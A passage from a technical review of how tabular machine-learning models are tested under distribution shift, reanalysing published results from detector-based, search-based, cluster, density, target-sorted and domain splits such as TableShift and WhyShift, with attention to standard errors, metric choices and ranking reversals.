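For an F1 averaged over many classes this is only a rough guide, and the true error is usually larger.

The OOD set for Aloi has 522 rows, so at least 478 of the table's 1,000 classes have no test row. TCL's score of 0.447 has a standard error of about 0.022. If two models' errors were independent, the standard error of the difference between their scores would be about 0.031. By that measure, TCL's lead over XGBoost, 0.119, is about four standard errors and unlikely to be noise, and TCCL's lead over ResNet, 0.073, is 2.4 standard errors. TCL leads ResNet by only 0.010, or roughly five rows. Testing both models on the same rows makes the comparison more precise, but even if exactly one of them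 were right on only 50 of the 522 rows, the standard error would be about 0.014, which is larger than the lead. TCL and ResNet are therefore level on Aloi.

Covertype has 631 OOD rows. TCL's lead over CatBoost there is 0.127, with a standard error of about 0.021, which is too large to be due to chance in which rows were chosen. The comparison did not include FT-T, which had the best published score on the usual Covertype split.

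The group gives no test-set sizes for Jannis and Higgs Small, but its rule makes the OOD side smaller than the ID side. This limits the number of test rows and so sets a minimum for the standard error of a difference in scores. That minimum is 0.003 for Jannis, where TCL leads by 0.001, and nearly 0.003 for Higgs Small, where TCL leads by 0.005. Of TCL's four first places, only the one on Covertype has a lead clearly larger than noise.

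A rough standard error for RMSE is RMSE/√(2n), if the prediction errors are normally distributed. For California Housing, which has 1,058 OOD rows, this is about 0.018. CatBoost, TCL, XGBoost, LightGBM and FT-T all score between 0.827 and 0.867, too close to rank with confidence. TCCL scores 0.745, better than all five by more than three standard errors. On Microsoft, which has 3,843 rows, ten of the twelve models with a score lie between 0.733 and 0.746, and the standard error of the difference between two models is about 0.012. The 0.001 gap between CatBoost and TCCL is therefore too small to show which is better.

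These standard errors account only for which rows were drawn for the test set. Retraining a model with a different random seed also changes its score, so Gorishniy and colleagues trained each tuned model 15 times. The two detector-based studies report one score per model and table, with no measure of spread.

### The mix of targets on Adult

CatBoost and XGBoost have an F1 of about 0.93 on the Adult OOD rows, while the linear model classified 27% of them correctly. Ginanjar and colleagues take the high scores to mean that Adult "requires less generalization", and use this to explain why TCL scored lower than CatBoost. That may be true for boosted trees, but the linear model had its largest drop on Adult out of all six classification tables.

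The mix of targets might explain both results. On random rows, the linear model does little better than always guessing "$50,000 or less". Suppose it makes that guess for nearly all the OOD rows. Then about 73% of those rows must be people who earn more than $50,000. A useless model that predicts "more than $50,000" for everyone would have a precision of 0.73 and a recall of 1, so its F1 for that class would be

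2 × 0.73 × 1 / (0.73 + 1) ≈ 0.85

That is higher than TCL's 0.831 and only just below TCCL's 0.861.

But the row counts make this explanation doubtful. Adult contains 37,155 people who earn $50,000 or less and 11,687 who earn more, according to *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026). If 73% of the 9,067 OOD rows were high earners, about 6,640 of the 11,687 would be OOD, and only 13% of the remaining 39,775 rows would be high earners. Always guessing the lower income class would then be right on 87% of those rows. The linear model was right on only 80% of its ID training rows, so it would have to be seven points worse than that constant guess.

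A fitted model usually does at least as well as the constant guess on its training rows. If the linear model did, at least 20% of the ID rows are high earners, and high earners make up at most 40% of the OOD rows. The linear model must then have wrongly labelled at least a third of the OOD rows as high earners, perhaps because the detector picked out people with extreme values in some column. In that case the useless model's F1 would be at most 0.57, and TCL's 0.831 would be a real improvement on it. High earners may well be a minority of the OOD rows, then, contrary to the natural presumption. Neither paper gives the OOD class counts, which would settle the question.

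Neither paper specifies which kind of F1 it uses. With 100 or 1,000 classes, F1 has to be an average. A macro average gives every class equal weight, a weighted average gives common classes more weight, and a micro average equals accuracy when every row has one label. The useless model's 0.85 would become 0.42 with a macro average and 0.62 with a weighted one.

### Why R² can fall far below zero

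Ginanjar and colleagues see the negative R² values as a sign of how hard OOD prediction is. Part of the cause may be the formula. The constant guess in R² is the average of the *test* rows, which no model knows in advance. Suppose the loans in a lender's training table average 8,000 dollars, and a model simply predicts 8,000 for every new loan. If the OOD loans average 11,000 dollars with a standard deviation of 1,500, then

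R² = −(3,000 / 1,500)² = −4

If a model always predicts the training average, its R² is minus the square of the difference between the training and test averages, measured in standard deviations of the test targets. Its R² is therefore very negative if the averages are far apart or the test targets vary little. To score −6.03, as the linear model did on California Housing, it would have to miss the test average by about 2.5 standard deviations.

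R² can also be negative when errors are small, if the target values are close together. On Year, FT-T's RMSE fell from 8.86 on the usual split, as reported by Gorishniy and colleagues, to 6.46 on the OOD songs, while the linear model's R² dropped from 0.17 to −0.71. The simplest explanation is that the OOD songs came from a narrower range of years. Yahoo has the same pattern, with ResNet's RMSE falling from 0.757 to 0.639. On California Housing, however, FT-T's RMSE nearly doubled, from 0.459 to 0.867, so the OOD districts were harder to predict.

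The standard deviation of the OOD targets would show how much each of these effects contributes. It would also show whether any model beat a constant guess on the four regression tables, which the published RMSE values alone can't show.

### The same models on the usual splits

Gorishniy and colleagues tested networks and boosted trees on all ten of these datasets, plus Epsilon. They used one fixed split per dataset, random for most of them. The TCL study also tested eight of their models. The table below compares the four of these that Gorishniy and colleagues chose for their own comparison of networks with boosted trees. The left-hand scores are accuracy or RMSE, and the right-hand scores are F1 or RMSE.

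| Table | Usual split, best first | OOD rows, best first |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | CatBoost 0.874, XGBoost 0.872, FT-T 0.860, ResNet 0.857 | CatBoost 0.927, XGBoost 0.925, FT-T 0.782, ResNet 0.652 |
| Helena | FT-T and ResNet 0.398, CatBoost 0.388, XGBoost 0.377 | FT-T 0.153, CatBoost 0.152, XGBoost 0.127, ResNet 0.100 |
| Jannis | FT-T 0.739, ResNet 0.734, CatBoost 0.727, XGBoost 0.724 | ResNet 0.574, FT-T 0.572, CatBoost 0.533, XGBoost 0.532 |
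| Higgs Small | FT-T and ResNet 0.731, CatBoost 0.729, XGBoost 0.728 | ResNet 0.753, XGBoost 0.739, FT-T 0.738, CatBoost 0.718 |
| Aloi | FT-T 0.967, ResNet 0.966 | ResNet 0.437, FT-T 0.407 |
| Covertype | XGBoost 0.969, CatBoost 0.968, ResNet 0.967 | CatBoost 0.753, XGBoost 0.700, ResNet 0.694 |
| California Housing | CatBoost 0.423, XGBoost 0.431, FT-T 0.448, ResNet 0.478 | CatBoost 0.827, XGBoost 0.845, FT-T 0.867, ResNet 0.892 |
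| Year | FT-T 8.751, ResNet 8.770, XGBoost 8.819, CatBoost 8.837 | FT-T 6.461, ResNet 6.496, CatBoost 6.622, XGBoost 6.867 |
| Yahoo | XGBoost 0.732, CatBoost 0.740, ResNet 0.751 | ResNet 0.639, XGBoost 0.654, CatBoost 0.655 |
| Microsoft | CatBoost 0.741, XGBoost 0.742, ResNet 0.745 | CatBoost 0.733, ResNet 0.736, XGBoost 0.739 |

Models rank mostly the same on the OOD rows as on the usual split, and on Adult and California Housing the order is identical. Of the 44 pairs of models with a clear winner on the usual split, 33 have the same winner on the OOD rows. Most of the 11 reversals involve models that were almost level on the usual split. Only four reversed pairs were more than 1% apart there, and all four include ResNet, which falls behind CatBoost and XGBoost on Helena and overtakes both on Yahoo.

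Helena and Yahoo also have suspicious row counts. The Yahoo counts match those of the ranking challenge's official split, and the Helena and Year counts exactly match those of the split that Gorishniy and colleagues used. A threshold chosen by eye would be unlikely to produce the same numbers. The group may have copied the counts from the older benchmark or used the usual test rows for some of these tables. The Year scores are too far apart for the test rows to be the same, so a copying mistake is more likely there.

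This comparison has other weaknesses. F1 and accuracy can order models differently, so a reversal on one of the six classification tables may come from the change of metric alone. The left-hand scores come from ensembles that average the predictions of five trained copies of a model, and Gorishniy and colleagues tuned the boosted trees as well as the networks. The two studies may also have prepared the columns differently. The linear model got 23% on random Aloi rows, while an MLP got 95% on the usual split, and this gap may be due as much to how the linear model was fitted as to the table.

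A cleaner experiment would train all thirteen models on the same ID rows and score each on held-out ID rows and OOD rows, with the same metric and several seeds. Nobody appears to have done this or reused the splits. Later studies of shifted tables chose their test rows differently. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues, 2026) tested nine foundation models on three domain splits from TableShift, and *Rethinking GA2Ms* used new splits for its OOD tests, which a search algorithm created from existing tables.

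## Splits made by search, by clustering and by removing a region

A detector-based split picks test rows one at a time, by their scores. Other constructed splits move a whole group of rows into the test set, such as one region of the inputs, one cluster of similar rows, or every row at one end of the target's range. For a lender, the group might be all applicants with middling incomes and debts, or all the largest loans.

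### A search for the hardest region

*Rethinking GA2Ms* compares LightGBM with a spline model, which adds up smooth curves for single columns and smooth surfaces for pairs of columns. The researchers wanted to know whether smooth curves cope better than trees with a region that has no training rows. They therefore cut holes in existing tables and tested on the rows from each hole. A search decided where to cut:

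1. Choose a connected region inside the cloud of rows. The rows in it become the test set. Of the other rows, 90% go to training and 10% to validation.
2. Fit a simple model to the training rows and compute its R² on the test rows. One version of the search used k-nearest neighbours, which predicts the average target of the most similar training rows. The other used support-vector regression, which fits a smooth function.
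3. Let CMA-ES, an evolutionary search algorithm, move the region. It proposes 20 candidates at a time and draws the next 20 mostly from around those that the simple model predicted worst.
4. Save the cut each time R² drops, and stop after 20 saved cuts or 300 rounds.
5. Repeat the search five times, pool the saved cuts and sort them by R².
6. Divide the range of R² into thirds and keep the cuts in the lowest third. A model's OOD score is its average R² over these cuts, of which there were between 1 and 53 per table.

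The tables came from TALENT, a benchmark with 100 regression tables, of which 48 have only numeric columns. The search with nearest neighbours finished in reasonable time on 31 of them and the search with support-vector regression on 39, covering 41 tables in total. The researchers discarded any search whose hardest cut still had an R² above zero, which left 40 tables. They used the nearest-neighbour cuts for 28 of these and the support-vector cuts for 12. Where both searches had worked, they used the nearest-neighbour cuts unless the nearest-neighbour model had failed from the first cut and the support-vector model had not.

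They then ran LightGBM and the spline model on all 40 tables and removed a table if

- both models had an OOD R² below 0, so neither had learned anything useful about the hole (12 tables)
- both had an ID R² below 0.5, so neither could predict even ordinary rows (6 tables, 3 of which also broke the rule above)
- both had an OOD R² above 0.9, so the search had probably failed to create a real shift (3 tables)

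That removes 18 tables and leaves 22. (These counts come from the supplementary table. The main text gives 13 for the first rule and an overlap of 2, which would leave 20.)

On average across the 22 tables, LightGBM's R² fell by 0.247 more than the spline model's. The p-value was 0.006 with a bootstrap, which redraws the 22 tables many times, and 0.023 with a t-test. The size of the average difference depends on two outliers, a table of laptop prices (2.12) and one called treasury (1.25), which supply 62% of the total. Without them the average is 0.10, and the median over all 22 tables is about 0.12. The direction of the result doesn't depend on these two tables, because LightGBM lost more on 18 of the 22. If each table were a coin toss, 18 or more would happen about once in 460 times.

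The paper's tests concern the size of the drop. The supplementary table also gives the scores themselves, so it's possible to count how often the spline model was actually better:

| Tables | Spline model higher on ID rows | Spline model higher on OOD rows | LightGBM's R² fell further |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 kept | 15 | 16 | 18 |
| 18 removed | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| All 40 | 23 | 22 | 24 |

The spline model scored higher than LightGBM on 15 of the 22 tables on ID rows and on 16 on OOD rows. The ranking changed on only three tables. On a table of used Fiat 500s, the spline model led on ID rows and LightGBM led on OOD rows. The reverse happened on airfoil noise and on Brazilian house prices, where LightGBM's ID lead was 0.001. Mostly, the shift widened the spline model's existing lead, from a median of 0.01 to 0.14.

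LightGBM had the higher OOD score on 12 of the 18 removed tables. On two of them, both tables of computer activity, the spline model's OOD R² was −111 and −232, against about −5.5 for LightGBM. Adding just those two back would change the average difference from 0.247 in the spline model's favour to about 13.6 against it. An average that two tables can change that much is a poor summary, and the median difference over all 40 tables still slightly favours the spline model, at 0.05. But removing tables on which both models fail also hides how badly each one fails. The laptop table should have been removed too, since both models had a negative OOD R² there (−0.01 and −2.36), but it stayed in and had the largest difference of the tables kept.

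The builder of such a split chooses the region's shape, the simple model used to search for hard regions, the share of cuts to keep and the exclusion rules. The researchers chose nearest neighbours as the simple model because they judged it the least likely to bias the comparison. That judgement is open to doubt, since trees also predict from averages of nearby rows, and a removed region that is hard for one may be hard for the other. The search also uses the targets of the test rows, so it may select a region with few rows only because their targets happen to be unusual.

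On 12 of the 40 tables, both models kept an OOD R² above 0.5 even on the hardest splits.

### Removing a region from the training rows

In *What LLMs Know but Don't Say*, Rezaeimanesh, Thind and colleagues (2026) created the shift by changing the training set instead of the test set. They split the rows at random, with 80% for training and 20% for testing, then removed the training rows whose values in one column fell within a certain range. This imitates a hospital that has records only for younger patients but wants a model for everyone.

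They scored logistic regression (or linear regression, for numeric targets) after training on the full 80% and again after the removal. Here are some of their 15 tables:

| Table | Rows removed from training | Measure | Full training set | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Age under 28 | ROC-AUC | 0.809 | 0.414 |
| Stroke | Age over 32 | ROC-AUC | 0.842 | 0.608 |
| Heart failure | Ejection fraction under 30% | ROC-AUC | 0.849 | 0.746 |
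| Head and neck cancer | Age over 75 | ROC-AUC | 0.998 | 0.542 |
| Power plant output | Temperature above 13.51°C | Squared error | 21.2 | 514.9 |

Both columns of scores use the same test rows, so harder rows or a changed mix of targets can't explain any of the loss in performance. However, removing a region also makes the training set smaller, and this design can't separate the two effects. A comparison with a model trained after removing the same number of rows at random would separate them.

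The AUC of 0.414 on Adult is surprising because it is worse than random guessing. Without people under 28 in the training data, a model can't learn that the young rarely earn much, but it can still learn how income varies with education, occupation and hours worked. The paper may describe the split the wrong way round, since its appendix and summary table disagree about which side of the cut-off went into training for the concrete and airfoil tables.

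On the power plant data, the drop depended heavily on the model. Rezaeimanesh and colleagues also fitted a Bayesian version of the linear regression, which starts by assuming that every coefficient is close to zero. Its squared error after the removal was 23.6, almost as good as with the full training set. Presumably the narrow range of temperatures had made the plain regression's coefficients unstable, and a mild penalty on large coefficients was enough to fix this.

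The study's own method, LoID, replaces the neutral starting assumption with a language model's beliefs about whether each column raises or lowers the target. It reached 0.745 on Adult and recovered 42% of the lost performance on average, but only 1% on the power plant data. Whoever builds this kind of split chooses the column, the cut-off and the side to remove. A method that brings in outside knowledge gains most when the remaining rows are misleading about common knowledge, such as the effect of age on income. The study also chose its tables partly because performance on them dropped measurably when data were limited or shifted, which gives such a method room to help. It can't show a ranking reversal, because it scores only plain regression on both training sets.

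### Holding out a cluster

A builder who doesn't know which region to remove can let a clustering algorithm propose one. The usual choice is k-means. It starts with k centres, assigns every row to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its rows, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments settle. Leave-one-cluster-out then tests on one cluster and trains on the rest, for each cluster in turn. (The phrase "cluster-based cross-validation" can also mean the opposite. Spezia, Fontanari and Recamonde-Mendoza (2025), in *Comparing Cluster-Based Cross-Validation Strategies for Machine Learning Model Evaluation*, spread every cluster across all the test folds, so that each fold resembles the whole table.)

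Catania, Guerra and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Random Split for Assessing Statistical Model Performance*, tried cluster splits on a table of network connections, where the task is to recognise traffic from botnets (networks of hijacked computers). They drew 2,000 training and 1,000 test rows, 25 times for each kind of split. CatBoost's median balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on the two classes) was 0.91 with random splits, 0.82 with cluster splits and 0.75 with a dissimilarity split, which starts from a few rows and repeatedly moves the row most unlike them to the test set.

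A separate classifier, trained to recognise rows that don't belong with the training data, flagged 17% of the test rows in the cluster splits but only 6% in the dissimilarity splits, even though the cluster splits were easier. A random forest scored about the same as CatBoost throughout, so the choice of split didn't affect which of the two to pick.

Materials science uses cluster splits more than any other field covered here, because its researchers want to find materials unlike the known ones. Its standard benchmark, MatBench, however, uses ordinary cross-validation. *Benchmarking Materials Property Prediction Methods* (2020), which introduced MatBench, mentions leave-one-cluster-out as a possible variant. *MOOD* (2026) notes that the MatBench leaderboards still report only in-distribution scores.

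Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Task Fine-Tuning Enables Robust Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Atomistic Models*, compared ten models on three MatBench datasets with a random split and five shifted ones. The models are neural networks that read a crystal's atomic structure instead of a row of columns, so the results bear on the splits more than on the models in a tabular benchmark. For leave-one-cluster-out, they described each crystal by a list of numbers based on its electron orbitals and sorted the crystals into 50 clusters. These are the average errors of six of the models in predicting stiffness (the logarithm of the shear modulus), where lower is better:

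| Model | Random split | Leave-one-cluster-out | Rare inputs, in groups | Rare targets, in groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPA3-MFT | 0.061 | 0.077 | 0.069 | 0.053 |
| DPA3-FT | 0.063 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 0.053 |
| coGN | 0.069 | 0.102 | 0.142 | 0.082 |
| ALIGNN | 0.072 | 0.097 | 0.083 | 0.063 |
| MEGNet | 0.087 | 1.447 | 1.411 | 1.566 |
| CGCNN | 0.090 | 0.059 | 0.050 | 0.075 |

CGCNN, an early and simple network, ranked ninth of ten models on the random split and first on leave-one-cluster-out. This reversal deserves some suspicion because CGCNN's error was a third lower on the unfamiliar clusters than on random crystals, whereas every other model's error rose. Models trained on more data in the shifted splits, about 98% of the crystals with 50 folds against 80% with the five random folds, but this was true of all ten models, so it doesn't by itself explain why only CGCNN improved.

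MEGNet's scores are also odd. Its error was between 1.3 and 1.6 on every shifted split of this dataset, and about 1.5 on every shifted split of a quite different dataset, the formation energies of perovskite crystals. Two other networks show the same pattern. A faulty training run or a mistake in scaling the targets would explain such uniform errors better than distribution shift would. The scores at the top of the table are more believable. DPA3-MFT, the researchers' own model, came first on 13 of the 18 combinations of dataset and split, and second on four.

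The builder of a cluster split chooses the columns to cluster on, their scaling, the number of clusters and which clusters to hold out. With many small clusters, rows very similar to the test rows stay in the training set. *Benchmarking bandgap prediction in semiconductors under experimental and realistic evaluation settings* (2026) holds out only the cluster whose centre is farthest from the average material. This is a more extreme test than holding out each cluster in turn and averaging the results, but it provides only one test set.

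The features used for clustering matter too. *Benchmarking GNNs for OOD Materials Property Prediction with Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) argues that clusters based on a crystal's overall composition or structure can leave the same local arrangements of atoms on both sides of the split. The test would then be easier than it looks for networks that learn from local arrangements, so the paper proposes clustering on those instead. Similarly, splitting a table of loans by clusters of income and debt would hardly affect a model that relies mainly on job history.

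### Holding out the rarest rows

Instead of whole clusters, a test split can hold out rows from the sparsest parts of the data. Zhang and colleagues used kernel density to estimate how common each crystal is, based on its inputs in one version and its target value in the other. They sorted the rarest crystals into 50 clusters and picked one crystal from each. Each test fold was either one of these crystals alone or, in the grouped version shown in the table above, the crystal and its ten nearest neighbours.

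DPA3-MFT was the best model for refractive index on the random split but came fourth on the test with rare inputs, which has 50 folds of one crystal each. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to an exceptionally large error in one fold, so a single crystal can change a model's rank.

On perovskites, coGN had the smallest error on the random split, by 0.0001, but came sixth on both versions of the rare-target test. In the grouped version, its error rose from 0.027 to 0.093, while DPA3-MFT's rose only from 0.027 to 0.030. Rare targets aren't always harder to predict, since DPA3-MFT did better on single crystals with rare targets than on random ones in all three datasets.

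The clearest reversal comes from a larger test on molecules. The OOD rows were the tenth of the molecules with the least common target values, those in the tails of the distribution. Zhang and colleagues adapted one pretrained network in several ways, which included retraining the whole network on the new task and freezing it while training only a final layer. For the energy of a molecule's highest occupied orbital, the fully retrained network had less than half the ID error of the frozen one (0.0022 against 0.0046) but a larger OOD error (0.0156 against 0.0125). The frozen network ranked eighth of 15 models by ID error and first by OOD error. Both scores are averages over three runs that differed by about 0.0001, so random variation in training can't explain the change.

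When a split holds out the low-density tail of a dataset, the builder chooses the size of the tail, the smoothness of the density estimate, and whether to estimate density over inputs or targets. Pretrained models may have a hidden advantage on these splits. The network in these tests was pretrained on 31 collections of materials and molecules, some of which may resemble the held-out rows. Those rows are rare in the benchmark's training set but may not be new to the model.

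### Sorting by the target

The simplest constructed split sorts the table by its target and holds out the rows with the highest values for testing. A lender predicting how much each applicant will repay could train on the smaller amounts and test on the largest fifth.

With noisy data, holding out the rows with the largest target values also changes how the target relates to the inputs. Suppose that all applicants look identical in the table and repay 8,000 dollars on average, with a standard deviation of 1,500. If the amounts follow a normal distribution, the top fifth average about 10,100 dollars and the rest about 7,475. A model trained on the rest will predict 7,475 for everyone and miss the test average by more than 2,600 dollars. The split has created concept shift, because the same inputs go with larger amounts in the test set.

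Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) avoid the problem in *TabularMath* by using targets without noise. They had a language model turn 100 grade-school maths problems and 14 competition problems into programs, such as one that computes a final price from a base price, a discount and a tax rate. They ran each program on random inputs to produce a table of 2,048 rows, then sampled rows from it, 128 in most experiments, and held out the 20% with the largest answers.

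On the grade-school problems, 96% of the test answers were larger than any training answer, but 82% of the test rows had every input within its training range. The main score was the share of predictions that round to the correct whole number. The table shows this score averaged over the 100 grade-school problems, and the median R².

| Model | Accuracy, random split | Accuracy, largest answers | R², largest answers |
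|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN v2.5 | 39.5% | 7.8% | 0.76 |
| TabM | 9.8% | 0.3% | −1.18 |
| XGBoost | 5.2% | 0.0% | −4.06 |
| Linear regression | 17.2% | 14.7% | −0.76 |
| PySR (search for a formula) | 81.9% | 76.1% | 1.00 |

TabPFN was 22 points ahead of plain linear regression on the random split and 7 points behind it on the largest answers. This reversal comes from 14 of the 100 problems, in which the answer is a linear function of the inputs. On those, linear regression got every OOD answer right, while TabPFN got 33.5%. On the other 86, TabPFN was still ahead, with roughly 3.6% of answers right against 0.8%. The reversal also depends on the metric, since TabPFN has a much higher median R² than linear regression on the same rows. It followed the trend of the answers without hitting them exactly.

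The ranking also depends on the number of rows. With 128 rows, TabPFN's median OOD R² was far above TabM's. With 2,048 rows, TabM's rose to 0.46 and TabPFN's fell to 0.28. At that size, the two were nearly tied on random rows, at 0.999 and 1.000.

The builder of a target-sorted split chooses which end to hold out, how much of it, how many rows to train on and how to score the predictions. Holding out the highest target values puts boosted trees at a disadvantage, because they can't predict values far beyond those in training. *TabularMath* also gave the models different columns. Linear regression and PySR used only the original numbers, while TabPFN and the other tabular models received an average of 45 columns, including logarithms and remainders, and many of these columns were irrelevant to the answer.

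*Interpretable models for extrapolation in scientific machine learning* (Muckley, Saal and colleagues, 2022) used real scientific data to compare random forests and neural networks with linear regressions that each had a single, carefully constructed input. When the test rows lay within the range of the training data, the linear models had twice the error of the more complex models. When the task required extrapolation, their error was only 5% higher on average, and they were more accurate on about 40% of the tasks.

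## Test sets from another region, school or population

A domain split divides rows by the value of a recorded attribute, using some values for training and the rest for the OOD test set. For example, a lender could train a model on applicants from every region but one and test it on applicants from the remaining region.

### How a domain split is made

TableShift, the 2023 benchmark by Gardner and colleagues, contains 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks, each with one domain split. The voting task uses interviews from the American National Election Studies to predict whether a person votes in a presidential election. The training data come from outside the South, and the southern states form the OOD test set. This split imitates the situation of a pollster who has interviews from one part of the country and needs predictions for another. Turnout was 80.4% in the ID test set and 75.4% in the OOD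 test set.

The readmission task uses about 99,500 hospital stays of diabetic patients at 130 US facilities to predict whether the patient returns within 30 days. The table records 21 admission sources, such as a doctor's referral or a transfer from another hospital. Gardner and colleagues trained on 20 of them and held out the emergency room, which accounts for 57% of all rows.

In every task, the researchers randomly split the rows in the training domain into 80% for training, 10% for validation and 10% for the ID test set. The OOD test set is 90% of the held-out domain. They chose each model's settings by its accuracy on the ID validation rows, so the held-out domain did not affect that choice.

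The builder still has to choose which value to hold out. Gardner and colleagues admitted a task only if well-tuned boosted trees showed a statistically significant gap. When previous research suggested a realistic split, they kept it if the gap was at least one percentage point. Otherwise they held out each value in turn and kept the one with the largest gap. They chose the emergency room through this kind of search. For sepsis prediction, they first split by hospital, found no gap, and split by length of stay instead.

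Moving the sepsis model to another hospital did no measurable harm, but TableShift's rule discards cases like this. Its gaps therefore can't show how often a change of domain hurts a model.

*BEDS-Bench* (Avati, Seneviratne and colleagues, 2021) divides intensive-care records from a hospital in Boston and a children's hospital in Zhejiang by age group, by sex and by database, then trains a model on each subset and tests it on all the others. This avoids having to choose a single held-out domain, but some of the pairs, such as newborns and adults, are so unlike that nobody would train a model on one to use on the other. The Boston records contain 6,646 types of bedside measurement and the Zhejiang records only 19, so the researchers had to drop most of the Boston columns to combine the databases.

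### TableShift's results

Gardner and colleagues compared 19 methods: three boosted-tree libraries, six neural networks, and ten training methods meant to cope with shift. OOD accuracy was lower than ID accuracy on every task. The drop for the better of tuned XGBoost and LightGBM ranged from 1.25 points for predicting income in New England to 34.49 points for predicting whether pupils at ten unseen schools would answer a question correctly.

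No method consistently beat the boosted trees. CatBoost had the highest average, reaching 99.4% of the best OOD accuracy that any method achieved on a task. FT-Transformer followed with 96.8%, and XGBoost and LightGBM each reached 96.4%.

The gap was correlated with the change in the label distribution, at about 0.7. Gardner and colleagues measured this change as the squared difference between the shares of positive labels in the ID and OOD test sets. Part of the correlation is arithmetic. The table below compares CatBoost with a constant guess that always predicts the more common label in the training domain.

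| Task | Held-out domain | Constant guess, ID | Constant guess, OOD | CatBoost, ID | CatBoost, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer by a pupil | Ten schools | 69.5% | 43.7% | 94.3% | 58.4% |
| Overdue home-equity loan | Applicants with poor outside risk scores | 74.5% | 43.1% | 72.7% | 58.2% |
| Public health insurance | People with disabilities | 77.6% | 36.4% | 81.4% | 69.0% |
| Hospital readmission | Emergency room | 58.4% | 50.6% | 65.9% | 61.8% |
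| Sepsis | After 47 hours in intensive care | 98.8% | 92.5% | 98.8% | 92.5% |
| High blood lead in children | Low-income families | 97.1% | 92.0% | 97.1% | 92.0% |
| Voting | The South | 80.4% | 75.4% | 88.3% | 85.5% |
| High income | New England | 67.9% | 60.2% | 83.2% | 81.4% |

On the blood-lead task, all twelve methods that ran had the same accuracy as the constant guess on both test sets. On sepsis, only LightGBM did better, by 0.3 points on the OOD rows. Accuracy therefore can't meaningfully rank the models on these tasks. The gaps between in-distribution and OOD accuracy arise because the rare outcome is more common in the held-out domain.

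On the home-equity task (HELOC), eight of the twelve methods, including XGBoost, scored exactly the same as the constant guess. Their gap is 31.4 points, compared with 22.6 for LightGBM, which is the figure TableShift lists for the task, and 14.5 for CatBoost. CatBoost was slightly worse than the constant guess on the ID rows and had the best OOD score, 58.2%. But 56.9% of the OOD borrowers fell seriously behind on their payments, so predicting that outcome for every OOD borrower would be almost as accurate as CatBoost.

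### What the correlation of 0.81 leaves out

Across all tasks and models, ID and OOD accuracy had a correlation of 0.81. Gardner and colleagues concluded that improving a model's ID score is likely to improve its OOD score. But the correlation pools easy tasks with hard ones. Every reasonable model scores about 97% on unemployment and about 65% on readmission, and OOD scores are also high for unemployment and low for readmission. This difference between tasks alone produces a strong correlation, however the models rank within each task.

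Suppose three models score 97, 96 and 95 on the ID rows of an easy task and 93, 94 and 95 on its OOD rows. On a hard task they score 67, 66 and 65 on the ID rows and 61, 62 and 63 on the OOD rows. The best ID model is the worst OOD model on both tasks, yet the correlation over all six points is 0.99. Similarly, ID accuracy and label change together explain over 99% of the variation in OOD accuracy, but most of that variation is between tasks, so this finding does not by itself show that ID accuracy ranks models correctly within a task.

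A lender choosing a model has one task, so the order within a task matters more. TableShift's detailed scores show several patterns:

- **Same order.** On predicting low graduation rates at colleges, the same three methods came first, second and third on both test sets, with CatBoost ahead.
- **A tie on the ID rows that the OOD rows break.** On readmission, NODE (a neural network modelled on decision trees), CatBoost and LightGBM scored 65.9%, 65.9% and 65.8% on the ID rows. On the emergency patients they scored 62.4%, 61.8% and 59.8%, and LightGBM dropped from third place to tenth. With 50,968 OOD rows, the standard error of each score is about 0.2 points, so this difference is real.
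- **A reversal that may be chance.** On voting, XGBoost was first of 19 on the ID rows and tied for eleventh in the South, while the MLP moved from joint second to first. The ID test set has only 520 rows, and XGBoost's lead over the MLP there was about three people.
- **A clear reversal.** On income, NODE beat label group DRO, a method that concentrates on whichever class the model predicts worst, by 1.2 points on the ID rows (83.1% against 81.9%). It lost to it by 0.8 points in New England (81.0% against 81.8%). Both test sets have over 75,000 rows, and both differences are at least four standard errors.

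The ranking also reversed on public health insurance, where the MLP was 0.3 points ahead of XGBoost on the ID rows and 4.9 points behind on people with disabilities. ID scores are a reasonable guide to which models are poor, but they often can't separate the leading models, which are the ones a lender would choose between.

The ten training methods designed for shift include distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), which trains for the worst case among distributions near the training data, and domain generalisation, which trains for similar performance across several training domains. Gardner and colleagues found weak evidence that some of these methods narrow the gap by lowering ID accuracy. On the tasks with more than one training domain, the average gap was 4.1 points for group DRO and 6.8 for CatBoost.

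However, these averages cover different tasks. Group DRO's average excludes the schools task, which has the largest gap, because training on its more than 700 domains was impractical. On the nine tasks with results for both methods, CatBoost's average gap is 3.5 points, smaller than group DRO's, and its accuracy is higher on both the ID rows (85.3% against 83.2%) and the OOD rows (81.8% against 79.1%). The published averages are therefore weaker evidence that robust training narrows the gap than they appear to be.

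### WhyShift and the move from one state to another

Liu and colleagues built a second benchmark, WhyShift, in the same year. It tests 22 algorithms, with 200 settings each, on five tables from the US census and from traffic records, for a total of more than 86,000 trained configurations. Most of its splits train on one place and test on another, such as California and Puerto Rico, or New York City and Bogotá.

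Their main question was how much of each drop in accuracy comes from concept shift. They used a method from *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023), which compares the two places on a shared set of inputs that are reasonably common in both. In the lender's case, it would work like this:

1. Score the home model on home applicants.
2. Reweight the home applicants so that their incomes match the shared set, and score the model again. Any change so far is due to covariate shift.
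3. Keep the shared incomes but use the new region's repayment outcomes. This change is due to concept shift.
4. Score the model on all the new applicants. This last change is again due to covariate shift.

If some applicants in the new region have incomes that no one in the home region has, the shared set excludes them, and their effect counts as covariate shift whatever their repayment rate. Covariate shift and concept shift are separated in order to choose a remedy. Reweighting the existing rows can help with covariate shift, while concept shift may call for adding a missing column or collecting new labelled rows from the target region.

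The table covers the seven splits that Liu and colleagues studied most closely. For each split, it gives the drop in accuracy of the best XGBoost model, the share of that drop due to concept shift, and the R² of a straight line fitted to the source and target accuracies of all trained configurations.

| Task | Trained on | Tested on | Drop (points) | Due to concept shift | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
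| Taxi ride over 30 minutes | New York City | Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Income | California | Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Changed address | Mississippi | Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
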